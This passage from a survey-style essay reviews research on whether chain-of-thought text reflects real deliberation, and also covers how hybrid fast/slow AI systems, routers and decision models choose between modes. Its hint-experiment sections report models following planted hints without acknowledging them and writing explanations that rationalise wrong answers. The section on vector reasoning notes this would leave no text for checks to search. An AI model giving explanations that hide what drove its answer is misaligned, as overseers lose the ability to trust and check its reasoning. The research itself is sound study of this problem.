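The length of a chain of thought can reflect effort whatever the text says, but calling the text System 2 assumes that the deliberation happens there. That assumption would be wrong if models settled on an answer internally and then wrote reasons to fit, as Wason and Evans thought people did in the card selection task. Evidence of reasoning within a single forward pass would also count against the usual view, which treats the pass as mere association.

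### Hints that change the answer

To find out whether a chain of thought gives the real reason for an answer, researchers plant a reason and look for it in the text:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a wrong option, and asks again.
3. If the answer switches to that option, the researcher concludes that the hint caused the switch.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

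The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint. If a hint switches 200 answers and 50 of the chains mention it, the rate is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues without mentioning them, and often wrote explanations that justified the wrong answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

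In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The table shows the results for the five hints that added text to the question.

| Hint | What the added text claimed | Answers switched | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
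| Metadata | A tag attached to the question marks this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

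DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may also have changed in the meantime. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. For Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent under a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. So no single percentage deserves much weight, though under both methods models sometimes did not mention the hint.

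Some of the apparent omissions may be cases where the hint didn't cause the model to switch its answer. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer to a question that is hard for it, and some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. This matters most for the consistency hint, where only about 11 per cent of answers switched, compared with 54 per cent for the unethical hint. Chance matches could explain part of the consistency hint's low score.

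People who read only the final answer learn even less about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. In 11.8 per cent, neither mentioned it.

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still have produced the answer. The hint could lead the model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and the model could then choose C because of that argument. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) supports this by inserting reasons directly into the model's thinking. One inserted passage was an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Such passages affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose that influence.

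*What's the plan?* (2026) argues that a model that rationalises a suggested answer must have been considering that answer before it started writing. This doesn't follow from the hint experiments alone, because the hint stays in the prompt and could bias each step slightly towards that answer as the model writes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from inside one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model with a network that is easier to interpret, traced which internal features led to each word, and checked the result by suppressing those features in the original model. In one problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presented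 that as the cosine. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64 instead, Claude actually calculated the root and got it right whatever the user suggested.

So the same model's written reasoning can match its computation on one problem and misrepresent it on another. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurs.

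### Human reports about human reasons

Claude 3.5 Haiku also misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel calculations, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes.

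Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people also misreport the causes of their judgments, so it would be unfair to conclude from a model's inaccurate explanation that it did no reasoning. In the addition example, the model plainly did calculate. Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 thinking also doesn't require people to know what caused their conclusions.

But explanations given afterwards are a poor comparison for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Position*, and cite Nisbett and Wilson only on explanations after the fact. A closer parallel would be to give Young's hints to people thinking aloud, but Young tested only models, so there is no human rate to compare with the 69.7 per cent.

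### Dots instead of reasoning

Another way to test whether the content of a chain of thought matters is to replace it with meaningless text, such as a row of dots. If the dots helped as much, the model would need only the extra computation.

Each dot gives the network one more position to compute at, but the dot is the same whatever the network computes there. Unlike a written step, it can't carry a result back to the first layer, so dots add room for more parallel calculations without allowing a longer sequence of dependent steps.

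In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the chain of thought with dots gave no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with special training on problems they could split into parallel parts. Recent large models benefit without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two such models on four kinds of question, adding dots, letters or counting numbers before the answer.

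| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a known fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two known facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the model must first work out | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Brauer and colleagues then translated the network's activations at each dot into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the first number appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

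To check that the model used these numbers, the researchers copied the stored results at the dots from one question into another. On the task with one fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

When the model solved the equations with filler dots, the results of the steps appeared at the dots in order from earlier layers to later ones, as they did when it answered without filler. When it wrote out a chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions, and don't reproduce what a chain of thought does.

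Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models. Counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on sums with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication. Several other models gained nothing. GPT-5.5 already got 99.8 per cent of the sums right with reasoning switched off and without counting first.

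The gains from filler were small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems, and they have more than one cause. In one test, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, so the gain can't have come from computation on the question at those positions. For some models, then, part of the benefit of written reasoning may come from having more positions, but most of it depends on what the reasoning contains.

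Earlier tests altered the content less drastically. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reworded the written reasoning, which would have destroyed any message hidden in the exact choice of words, and concluded that such messages were not an important source of the gain in accuracy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning short and found that the model often needed relatively little of it to reach the same answer. That could mean the model could already produce the answer without the reasoning, or that the first few steps contained the difficult part.

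### Reasoning without "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before going back over a step, and researchers have taken these words as a sign of a switch from System 1 to System 2. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) made these words, and others such as "however", "maybe" and "but", very unlikely to appear in the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy barely changed and the average response was about 1,000 tokens shorter.

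When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, another "wait" became about a hundred times more likely over the next 20 tokens. Much of the models' apparent second-guessing may therefore be a verbal habit.

The experiment removed the words that signal a check, but the model could still check a step without them. The result shows that this model could do well without sounding hesitant. It gives little evidence about whether the model needed the equations, and it may not hold for larger models or harder problems.

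### The case against calling the text thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against calling the tokens a model writes before its answer thoughts or reasoning traces. Training usually rewards only the right answer, so nothing forces the text to be valid reasoning. Text that resembles a person's scratch work may just imitate the human writing in the training data.

Their main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check the reasoning. They trained transformers on mazes, each paired with a standard search program's record of solving it and the resulting path. The trained models wrote their own search records before giving a path, but valid records were only loosely associated with correct paths.

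The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so each record described the wrong maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that it mattered more for the records to follow a consistent pattern than to be meaningful. Reinforcement learning then made the models trained on swapped records more accurate, though the records they produced remained almost entirely invalid.

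Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the text as an addition to the prompt that happens to help. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful when

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

This condition does not require A to make sense to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly concludes that the text seems to improve performance but has no reliable meaning for the user.

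They also object to reading anything into a model's "aha" because, they argue, the model has no internal state that could suddenly change, and the next pass differs only by one extra word. That is true of the text, but it leaves out the results that the network stores at each position. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment, changing the stored results at the dots, but not the dots themselves, changed some answers. An "aha" could also come with a change in the stored results, though the word alone is not evidence of one.

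The maze experiments give good reason not to assume that a model's written reasoning correctly describes how it found its answer, but they don't show that models can reach their answers without writing it. Incomplete or misleading text can still contain a computation that the answer depends on, just as someone's rough notes may contain the subtotals they need without explaining why they chose the method.

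*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a version of this for the most strongly sequential tasks, whose steps can't be done in parallel. In the proof, a model writes a chain of reasoning about a question, and a simple procedure replaces the chain with other text before the model answers. If the replacement doesn't depend on the chain's content, accuracy falls to what a model could achieve without the chain. No training can prevent this, because the limit is on what a transformer can compute in a fixed number of passes. The model therefore needs the chain's content on such tasks, although that content could be in a form no reader understands.

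The theorem and the maze results are compatible if the mazes were not that sequential, or if the seemingly irrelevant records still carried useful information. The difference between useful and readable text matters for the question of System 2. A working memory has to hold what later steps need, but it doesn't have to be readable to anyone else. Yet researchers who say that a model considers alternatives or supposes something for the sake of argument usually rely on the content of its text. If Kambhampati and colleagues are right, that content is weak evidence that the model meets the other half of Evans and Stanovich's definition, the ability to separate suppositions from beliefs.

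### Combining facts in a single pass

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a direct link between the two cities and, at the same time, a route that first identifies the state as Texas. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The network did more than associate Dallas with Austin. It represented an intermediate result that nobody had written down and used it in a second step. That step also worked when the researchers substituted another state, which looks a little like what Sloman called rule-based thinking, where one rule is applied to many cases.

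Greenblatt tested more models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026). A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model had to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing out any intermediate steps. The questions combined facts in ways models were unlikely to have memorised.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
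|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The results for Claude and Gemini are with filler (counting to 300). Without it, Gemini scored 46 and 18 per cent. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be fully switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

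How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could not combine two invented facts that researchers had taught them, but sometimes succeeded when one of the two was real.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A forward pass can also prepare for words that come later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write a line ending in "habit" instead. When the researchers activated the features for a word they chose in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found signs of this planning in only about half the poems they examined.

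*What's the Plan?* reports that, in many models, steering in advance can change the rhyme or the answer to a question. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a narrower effect. They could predict the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break in the largest models of three families. But replacing that state with one from a different poem changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared up to 63 per cent of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept using the last word of the first line rather than the rhyme information present at the line break.

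*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which the planned word must also influence the words that lead up to it, as when a model chooses "an" because it plans to write "accountant". Some models passed in simple cases like this one. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

These findings show that a forward pass does more than match an input to a familiar output. They also make it more plausible that ChatGPT-4 solved some of Hagendorff and colleagues' problems with a short internal calculation rather than a trained intuition, though nobody traced that model's computation. They don't show that the pass is Type 2 thinking, because a process can have several steps and still run automatically, and a forward pass can't stop to reconsider a step. One would also expect the collapse at four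 steps if the layers impose a limit that written reasoning can extend.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can feed its results back into the network without putting them into words. After the last layer, the network's state is a vector of thousands of numbers, and writing a token reduces it to one choice from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits of information.

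Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reason without reducing its internal state to a token. As Baherwani and colleagues describe the method, the model takes the vector from its last layer as its next input, in place of a token. Unlike filler dots, the vector changes with each step, so the model can build on its own results without writing them in words.

Other methods fall in between. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in a small set of tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language. Deng and colleagues (2024) removed the steps of a written chain of reasoning a few at a time during training, until the model gave only the answer. It still solved over half of a standard set of school mathematics problems.

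If a model of this kind can solve problems that need a working memory, then the working memory does not have to be in words. The System 2 label would have to refer to the repeated use of intermediate results, which readers can see in a chain of thought but not in a series of vectors. Researchers also could not carry out the last step of the hint experiment, because there would be no text to search for the hint.

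## How fast and slow modes are built into AI systems

An AI system that can answer either quickly or slowly needs some way of choosing between the two. De Neys argues that psychologists have no workable account of how people make this choice, but engineers have to specify how a system will make it before the system can run. Their designs differ in what the fast and slow parts are, whether the parts share parameters, and what switches between them.

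### One model with a setting

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Users can choose standard mode, in which the model answers at once, or extended thinking mode, in which it writes a chain of thought first. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), compares this with the way people use a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. In *Think smart, not hard*, Brodsky quotes an Anthropic spokesperson making the same point, that people "don't have two separate brains for fast versus deep thinking".

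The comparison is a reasonable argument against selling two separate models, but it doesn't help settle the dispute in psychology, which is about what happens within a single brain.

Developers who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet through its API could also set a thinking budget, a maximum number of thinking tokens, up to the model's output limit of 128,000. Thinking tokens cost the same as other output, $15 per million, so a 500-token answer cost 0.75 cents on its own and about 31 cents with 20,000 tokens of thinking.

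Thinking budgets are awkward to set because the user has to guess in advance how much thinking a question needs. Kraishan's token counts also showed that a budget can be a poor predictor of how much a model writes. Developers have since moved towards coarser settings that leave more of the decision to the model. In November 2025, Google replaced the numerical budget of Gemini 2.5 with a thinking level in Gemini 3, and Anthropic introduced an effort setting with Claude Opus 4.5. The effort setting affects the length of the answer and the number of tool calls as well as the thinking.

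Anthropic added adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, letting the model decide whether to think and for how long. An IBM manager whom Brodsky interviewed a year earlier had described this kind of self-regulation as the next step for hybrid models. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model almost always thinks at high effort but may skip thinking on simple problems at lower effort. The effort setting therefore changes how likely the model is to think, more than it switches thinking on or off. The experiment on position bias in Claude Opus 5, a later model, fits this description, since changing the effort setting changed how often the model reasoned.

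Turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer, because the model can still reason in its visible reply. The Claude models did this when Halimeh and colleagues had them count letters.

### Training one network for both modes

Anthropic has published little about how it trained these modes. The technical report on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba released in April 2025, describes the process for its largest models in four stages:

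1. The developers trained the model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science.
2. They used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers to improve its reasoning.
3. They trained it on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. A short flag in the user's message told the model which kind of reply to give.
4. They used reinforcement learning again on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the flag.

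The third stage creates the fast mode. Its examples without thinking still include a thinking phase, but the phase is empty, so the model learns to answer directly after an empty phase. Both modes use the same parameters and differ in their input, so a developer can force the fast mode by inserting the empty phase. Ma and colleagues did almost the same thing to a DeepSeek model by filling its thinking phase with one sentence.

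Qwen3 also accepts a thinking budget. When the model reaches the limit, the program stops its thinking and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and that it must now answer from the thinking so far. The Qwen team did not train the model to answer from unfinished thinking, but they report that the ability emerged from the third stage. This is presumably because the model had learned to answer after both full and empty thinking phases, and a half-finished phase lies between the two.

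Combining the modes made the model worse at some tasks. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the last training stage raised the rate of correct switching from 88.7 to 98.9 per cent. But between the second and fourth stages, the model's thinking-mode score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 83.8 to 81.4 per cent. The team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills. In July 2025 they dropped the hybrid design and began releasing separate thinking and non-thinking versions, saying this would give the best quality. Anthropic's comparison with a single brain therefore describes one workable design, which another developer tried and abandoned.

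### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with two models and a router that chose between them for each message. A fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model took the harder ones. The system card, OpenAI's safety document for the release, calls them gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Developers using the programming interface bypassed the router and set the reasoning effort themselves, as Cherep and colleagues did in the basket game.

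According to OpenAI, the router considered the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and what the user asked for. Writing "think hard about this", for example, would call the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

Measured correctness rewards the router for sending a question to the model that gets it right. Preference and manual switching also reflect users' impatience, or their liking for one model's tone. A user who receives a fast, confident and wrong answer may have no reason to switch, so the router would learn nothing from the error. Similarly, people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem and never check it don't learn that they were wrong.

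Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had broken for part of the day after launch, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Within a week, OpenAI had added a menu that let users choose the fast model, the thinking model or automatic routing. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. They now got the fast model unless they selected the thinking model, so most users had to decide for themselves when to use it. OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to eventually merge the two models into one, which would make the router's choice itself.

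### Robots with networks at different speeds

A robot can't stop moving its hand while a large model works out a reply. Helix, a control system that the robot company Figure announced in February 2025, therefore runs two networks at once:

- System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It takes in camera images, the state of the robot's body and a spoken or written command, and updates its output seven to nine times a second.
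- System 1 has 80 million parameters. It sets the positions of the fingers, arms, head and torso 200 times a second.

System 2 sends System 1 a single vector that summarises what the robot should be doing. When System 2 sends eight vectors a second, System 1 issues 25 commands for each one. If someone moves the object the robot is reaching for, System 1 can adjust its aim from the camera images before the next vector arrives. The two networks have separate parameters, but Figure trained them together, using the errors in System 1's movements to adjust both. During training, Figure also gave System 2 slightly older images than it gave System 1, to imitate the delay on a real robot.

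NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots from March 2025, has a similar structure. Its vision-language model runs 10 times a second, and a second network produces 120 motor commands a second. The second network receives a set of vectors instead of one. It plans 16 movements at a time by starting from random numbers and refining them in four passes, so the fast network is the one that revises its output.

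Both networks in these robots run all the time, so nothing chooses between fast and slow. In that respect the robots resemble Sloman's theory, but they avoid the waiting that De Neys objected to, because System 1 uses the latest vector even if it is a little out of date.

The label "System 2" fits Helix's large network less well than it fits any of the language models. The network writes no chain of thought and produces each vector in one pass. It is slow only because it is about 90 times the size of the other network. Figure's numbering also stopped matching the psychology in January 2026, when the company added a System 0, which runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact.

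R³, a navigation system, does include a decision to deliberate. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Run, Ruminate, and Regulate*, built it to follow instructions such as "bring me the towel" through realistic simulated buildings. A network with about 160 million parameters, the Runner, chooses each step. If things go wrong, the Ruminator takes over. This is GPT-4o with a prompt that makes it describe the scene, revise its plan and then choose a direction. A separate Regulator makes the switch if any of three tests comes out positive:

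- The agent has returned to the same place too often, or its path has become too long.
- A small network trained on good and bad routes rates the current path as likely to fail.
- The Runner wants to stop, but GPT-4o looks at the scene and judges that this isn't the destination.

Zhong and colleagues report that R³ needed about a fifth as much time per action as other systems that use language models. On REVERIE, a test with loosely worded instructions, it beat the best earlier system by 3.28 points on a measure that rewards both reaching the goal and taking a short route. Once R³ switches to the Ruminator, though, it doesn't switch back before the task ends, whereas a person who has found the right corridor again usually stops thinking about every step.

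### Decision models

In September 2026 a start-up called TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it sells as a "System One Model". A program sends Jev some information and a list of questions, and gets back probabilities rather than text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of question: choosing one of up to 255 options, placing something on a scale of up to ten levels, and answering yes or no. For example, a program could send a customer's message and get back, all at once, probabilities for which department should handle it, how urgent it is and whether it contains personal data.

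Almeida (2026), the company's founder, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* and writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside the list, and it can still pick the wrong answer from the list.

TypeSafe trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the aim is that answers with a probability of 80 per cent should be right about 80 per cent of the time. The full method is unpublished, but Roitman explains the kind of scoring rule that TypeSafe says it uses. One such rule gives a yes-or-no prediction the penalty

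(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that 70 per cent of messages of a certain kind are spam. Stating 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. Stating 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and so does stating 0.5. The model does best by stating the true frequency.

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, using 346,009 requests that cost less than $10 in total. Jev scored 95 to 99 per cent on several tests of sentiment, common sense and school science, but did worse on fine distinctions, languages with little training data and judgments against a rubric. For comparison, the team gave the same questions to two ordinary language models with thinking disabled. They labelled the options with letters, ran one forward pass, and read off the probability of each letter as the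 next token. Jev beat the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 27 datasets and lost on nine, although most of its leads were within the margin of error.

So an ordinary language model can serve as a decision model if a program reads only the probabilities of its first token. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announces a service that uses GPT-6 Luna as a decision model. It answers questions with a fixed set of options, up to ten times faster than Luna's usual interface. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, notes that it offers the same three kinds of question as Jev. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), says that OpenAI adapted the existing reasoning model instead of training a separate one. A developer could use Luna for both the fast and slow parts of a system, whereas the two parts have different parameters when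 Jev is placed in front of a language model.

On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Jev did better on the questions that need calculation than on the rest, which doesn't fit the idea of Jev as pure intuition. The two language models showed the opposite pattern. Deußer and colleagues could rule out only shallow memorisation, so Jev's training data may have included some of the questions with their answers.

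### Routing with a confidence threshold

Developers often put a decision model in front of something slower. *Jev by TypeSafe AI in Workflow Orchestration and Process Intelligence* (Waehner, 2026) describes a gate with three outcomes. If the decision model's confidence is high, the program acts on its answer. If confidence is moderate, the case goes to a language model, and if it is low, the case goes to a person.

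The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that a bank routes customers' messages automatically, that sending one to the wrong team costs $5, and that passing it to a slower handler who always gets it right costs $0.50. If the fast model's answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × $5 on average. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × 5 < 0.50

which means when p is above 0.9. For a message that the model assigns to "lost card" with probability 0.96, acting has an expected cost of 20 cents, so the program routes it. For one at 0.64, the expected cost is $1.80, so the program hands it on.

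The calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev's answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5 per cent of the time. At the costs above, acting on those answers would be well worthwhile. Answers with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44 per cent of the time, but the program would hand those on anyway.

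The threshold fails on other material, such as HateXplain, a set of social media posts that people have labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that Jev was at least 90 per cent confident about 45.5 per cent of the posts, and that only 67.4 per cent of those answers were right. With the bank's costs, each automatic decision would lose about $1.63 on average (0.326 × $5). Sending every post to a person would cost less than a third as much. The same researchers sent Jev identical requests several times and found that its probabilities differed by up to 0.29 between runs. Jev nearly always picked the same option, but a case near the threshold might be decided automatically on one run and sent to a person on the next.

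Developers can correct some of this with examples of their own. The simplest method divides the model's scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If T is 2, a probability of 0.95 between two options shrinks to about 0.81. The correction keeps the options in the same order, so it changes which cases the model hands on but not which answer it ranks first. Islam chose T using 50 labelled messages and cut the calibration error by a third. *MedJev* (2026) reports substantial improvements on medical tasks from 50 to 200 labelled examples. In a Chinese-language interview, 虎嗅网's *Typesafe发布Jev* (2026), Almeida acknowledges that calibration still needs work.

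A deeper problem is that probabilities over a fixed list must add up to 1, even when the model has no basis for choosing. An even split between two options can therefore mean that both fit well or that neither does. Porcedda (2026) found in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* that Jev's probabilities behave as if the model were suppressing a third answer, "I don't know". Restoring that answer mathematically brought Jev's choice probabilities closer to the correct ones, raising a measure of the match from 0.771 to 0.978. A developer can also add such an option to the list. In a test with 150 kinds of request plus "none of these", Jev correctly chose "none of these" for 77.6 per cent of the requests that belonged to no category.

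### What starts the slow mode

The controllers in these systems act at different moments and on different information.

| Controller | When it decides | What it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| User's setting | Before the model starts | The user's view of the task |
| GPT-5's router | After the question, before any answer | The type of request and the user's wording |
| Adaptive thinking | As the model begins to reply | A habit from training |
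| Confidence gate | After a fast answer | The fast model's probabilities |
| R³'s Regulator | At every step of a task | Signs that the task is going badly |

A user's setting resembles an experimenter's instruction to stop and think. The user knows how serious a mistake would be, but often can't tell which questions have a tempting wrong answer, and the setting applies to easy and hard questions alike. A router chooses a model for each question separately, but it does so before there is an answer to check. If it chooses by how complicated a question looks, it will probably send the bat-and-ball problem to the fast model, since the problem is short and its numbers are simple.

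The confidence gate comes closest to the default-interventionist account of human thinking, in which a fast answer comes first and slow thinking may replace it. It also comes surprisingly close to De Neys's formula. When there are K options and the most probable one has probability p, Jev's documentation defines confidence as

(K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

For two options, Jev's confidence is 2p − 1, the difference between the two probabilities. De Neys defines uncertainty as 1 minus the difference between the strengths of two intuitions. If those strengths are probabilities, his uncertainty is 1 minus Jev's confidence, so a confidence gate starts deliberation under the same condition he proposed for people.

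In both people and gated AI systems, deliberation depends on the fast process being uncertain. On HateXplain, a third of Jev's most confident answers were wrong, and a confidence gate would have accepted all of them without deliberation. Doubt doesn't reliably trigger deliberation in people either, since many feel it and still give the tempting answer.

A gate that checks one decision at a time can also miss an error that shows only over a series of decisions. When Deußer and colleagues let Jev choose every action in text-based games, it often repeated actions that had had no effect. The Regulator's count of repeated visits would catch this, much as people notice that they have read a paragraph three times. Detecting repetition doesn't require knowing what the right action would have been.

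Some systems that pair a fast model with a slow one don't have to decide when to use the slow model, because it checks everything. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model verifies them all in one pass. This saves time because the large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate from simulations that drafting on a special chip could make large models up to 6.6 times faster for a single user. People can't check several answers in the time it takes to work out one, which is one reason they leave most of their first answers unchecked.

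Adaptive thinking is the most habit-like of these designs. Anthropic hasn't explained the mechanism in detail, but a language model can act only by writing tokens, so it presumably makes the choice by either opening a thinking phase or starting on the answer. If so, a quick process decides whether slow thinking happens. That would avoid the circularity De Neys pointed out, because the model would rely on what worked in training rather than on a conclusion it hasn't reached. Leibo and colleagues similarly describe human deliberation as a learned response to uncertainty.

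A person's habit, however, keeps changing with use. Someone who has worked through the bat-and-ball problem once may see the answer immediately the next time. A model that has solved a problem slowly starts the next conversation with the same parameters, so it has to work the problem out again unless its developers retrain it or a program gives it notes from the earlier attempt. OpenAI did keep retraining GPT-5's router on how people used it, but that changed where the router sent questions, not how much thinking they needed.

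## Why organisations adopt the distinction

A company that sells a model with fast and slow modes has chosen both to offer those modes and to describe them in terms taken from human thought. Brodsky quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who defended both choices, saying that the company's approach was "based on how the human brain works" and that it wanted quick and deep replies to be simple and cost-effective to use. A discovery about the brain could undermine the first reason but not the second.

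Companies have publicly cited cost, speed, accuracy and visible reasoning as motives. Observers have inferred others, such as winning users' trust, whether or not that trust is warranted.

### What 10,000 tokens of thinking cost

Maya Murad, a product manager at IBM Research, argues on economic grounds in Brodsky's article that not every question needs a 32-second pause. At Anthropic's launch price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 300-token answer cost 0.45 cents, and adding 10,000 thinking tokens raised the cost to about 15.5 cents.

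A business answering a million questions a month would have paid $4,500 for direct answers or $154,500 for answers with thinking, plus the cost of processing the questions.

The table shows the same calculation with the late November 2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The price shown for Haiku applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | 300-token answer | With 10,000 thinking tokens |
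|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | $15 | 0.45 cents | 15.5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | 0.015 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 0.3 cents | 10.3 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 1.2 cents | 41.2 cents |

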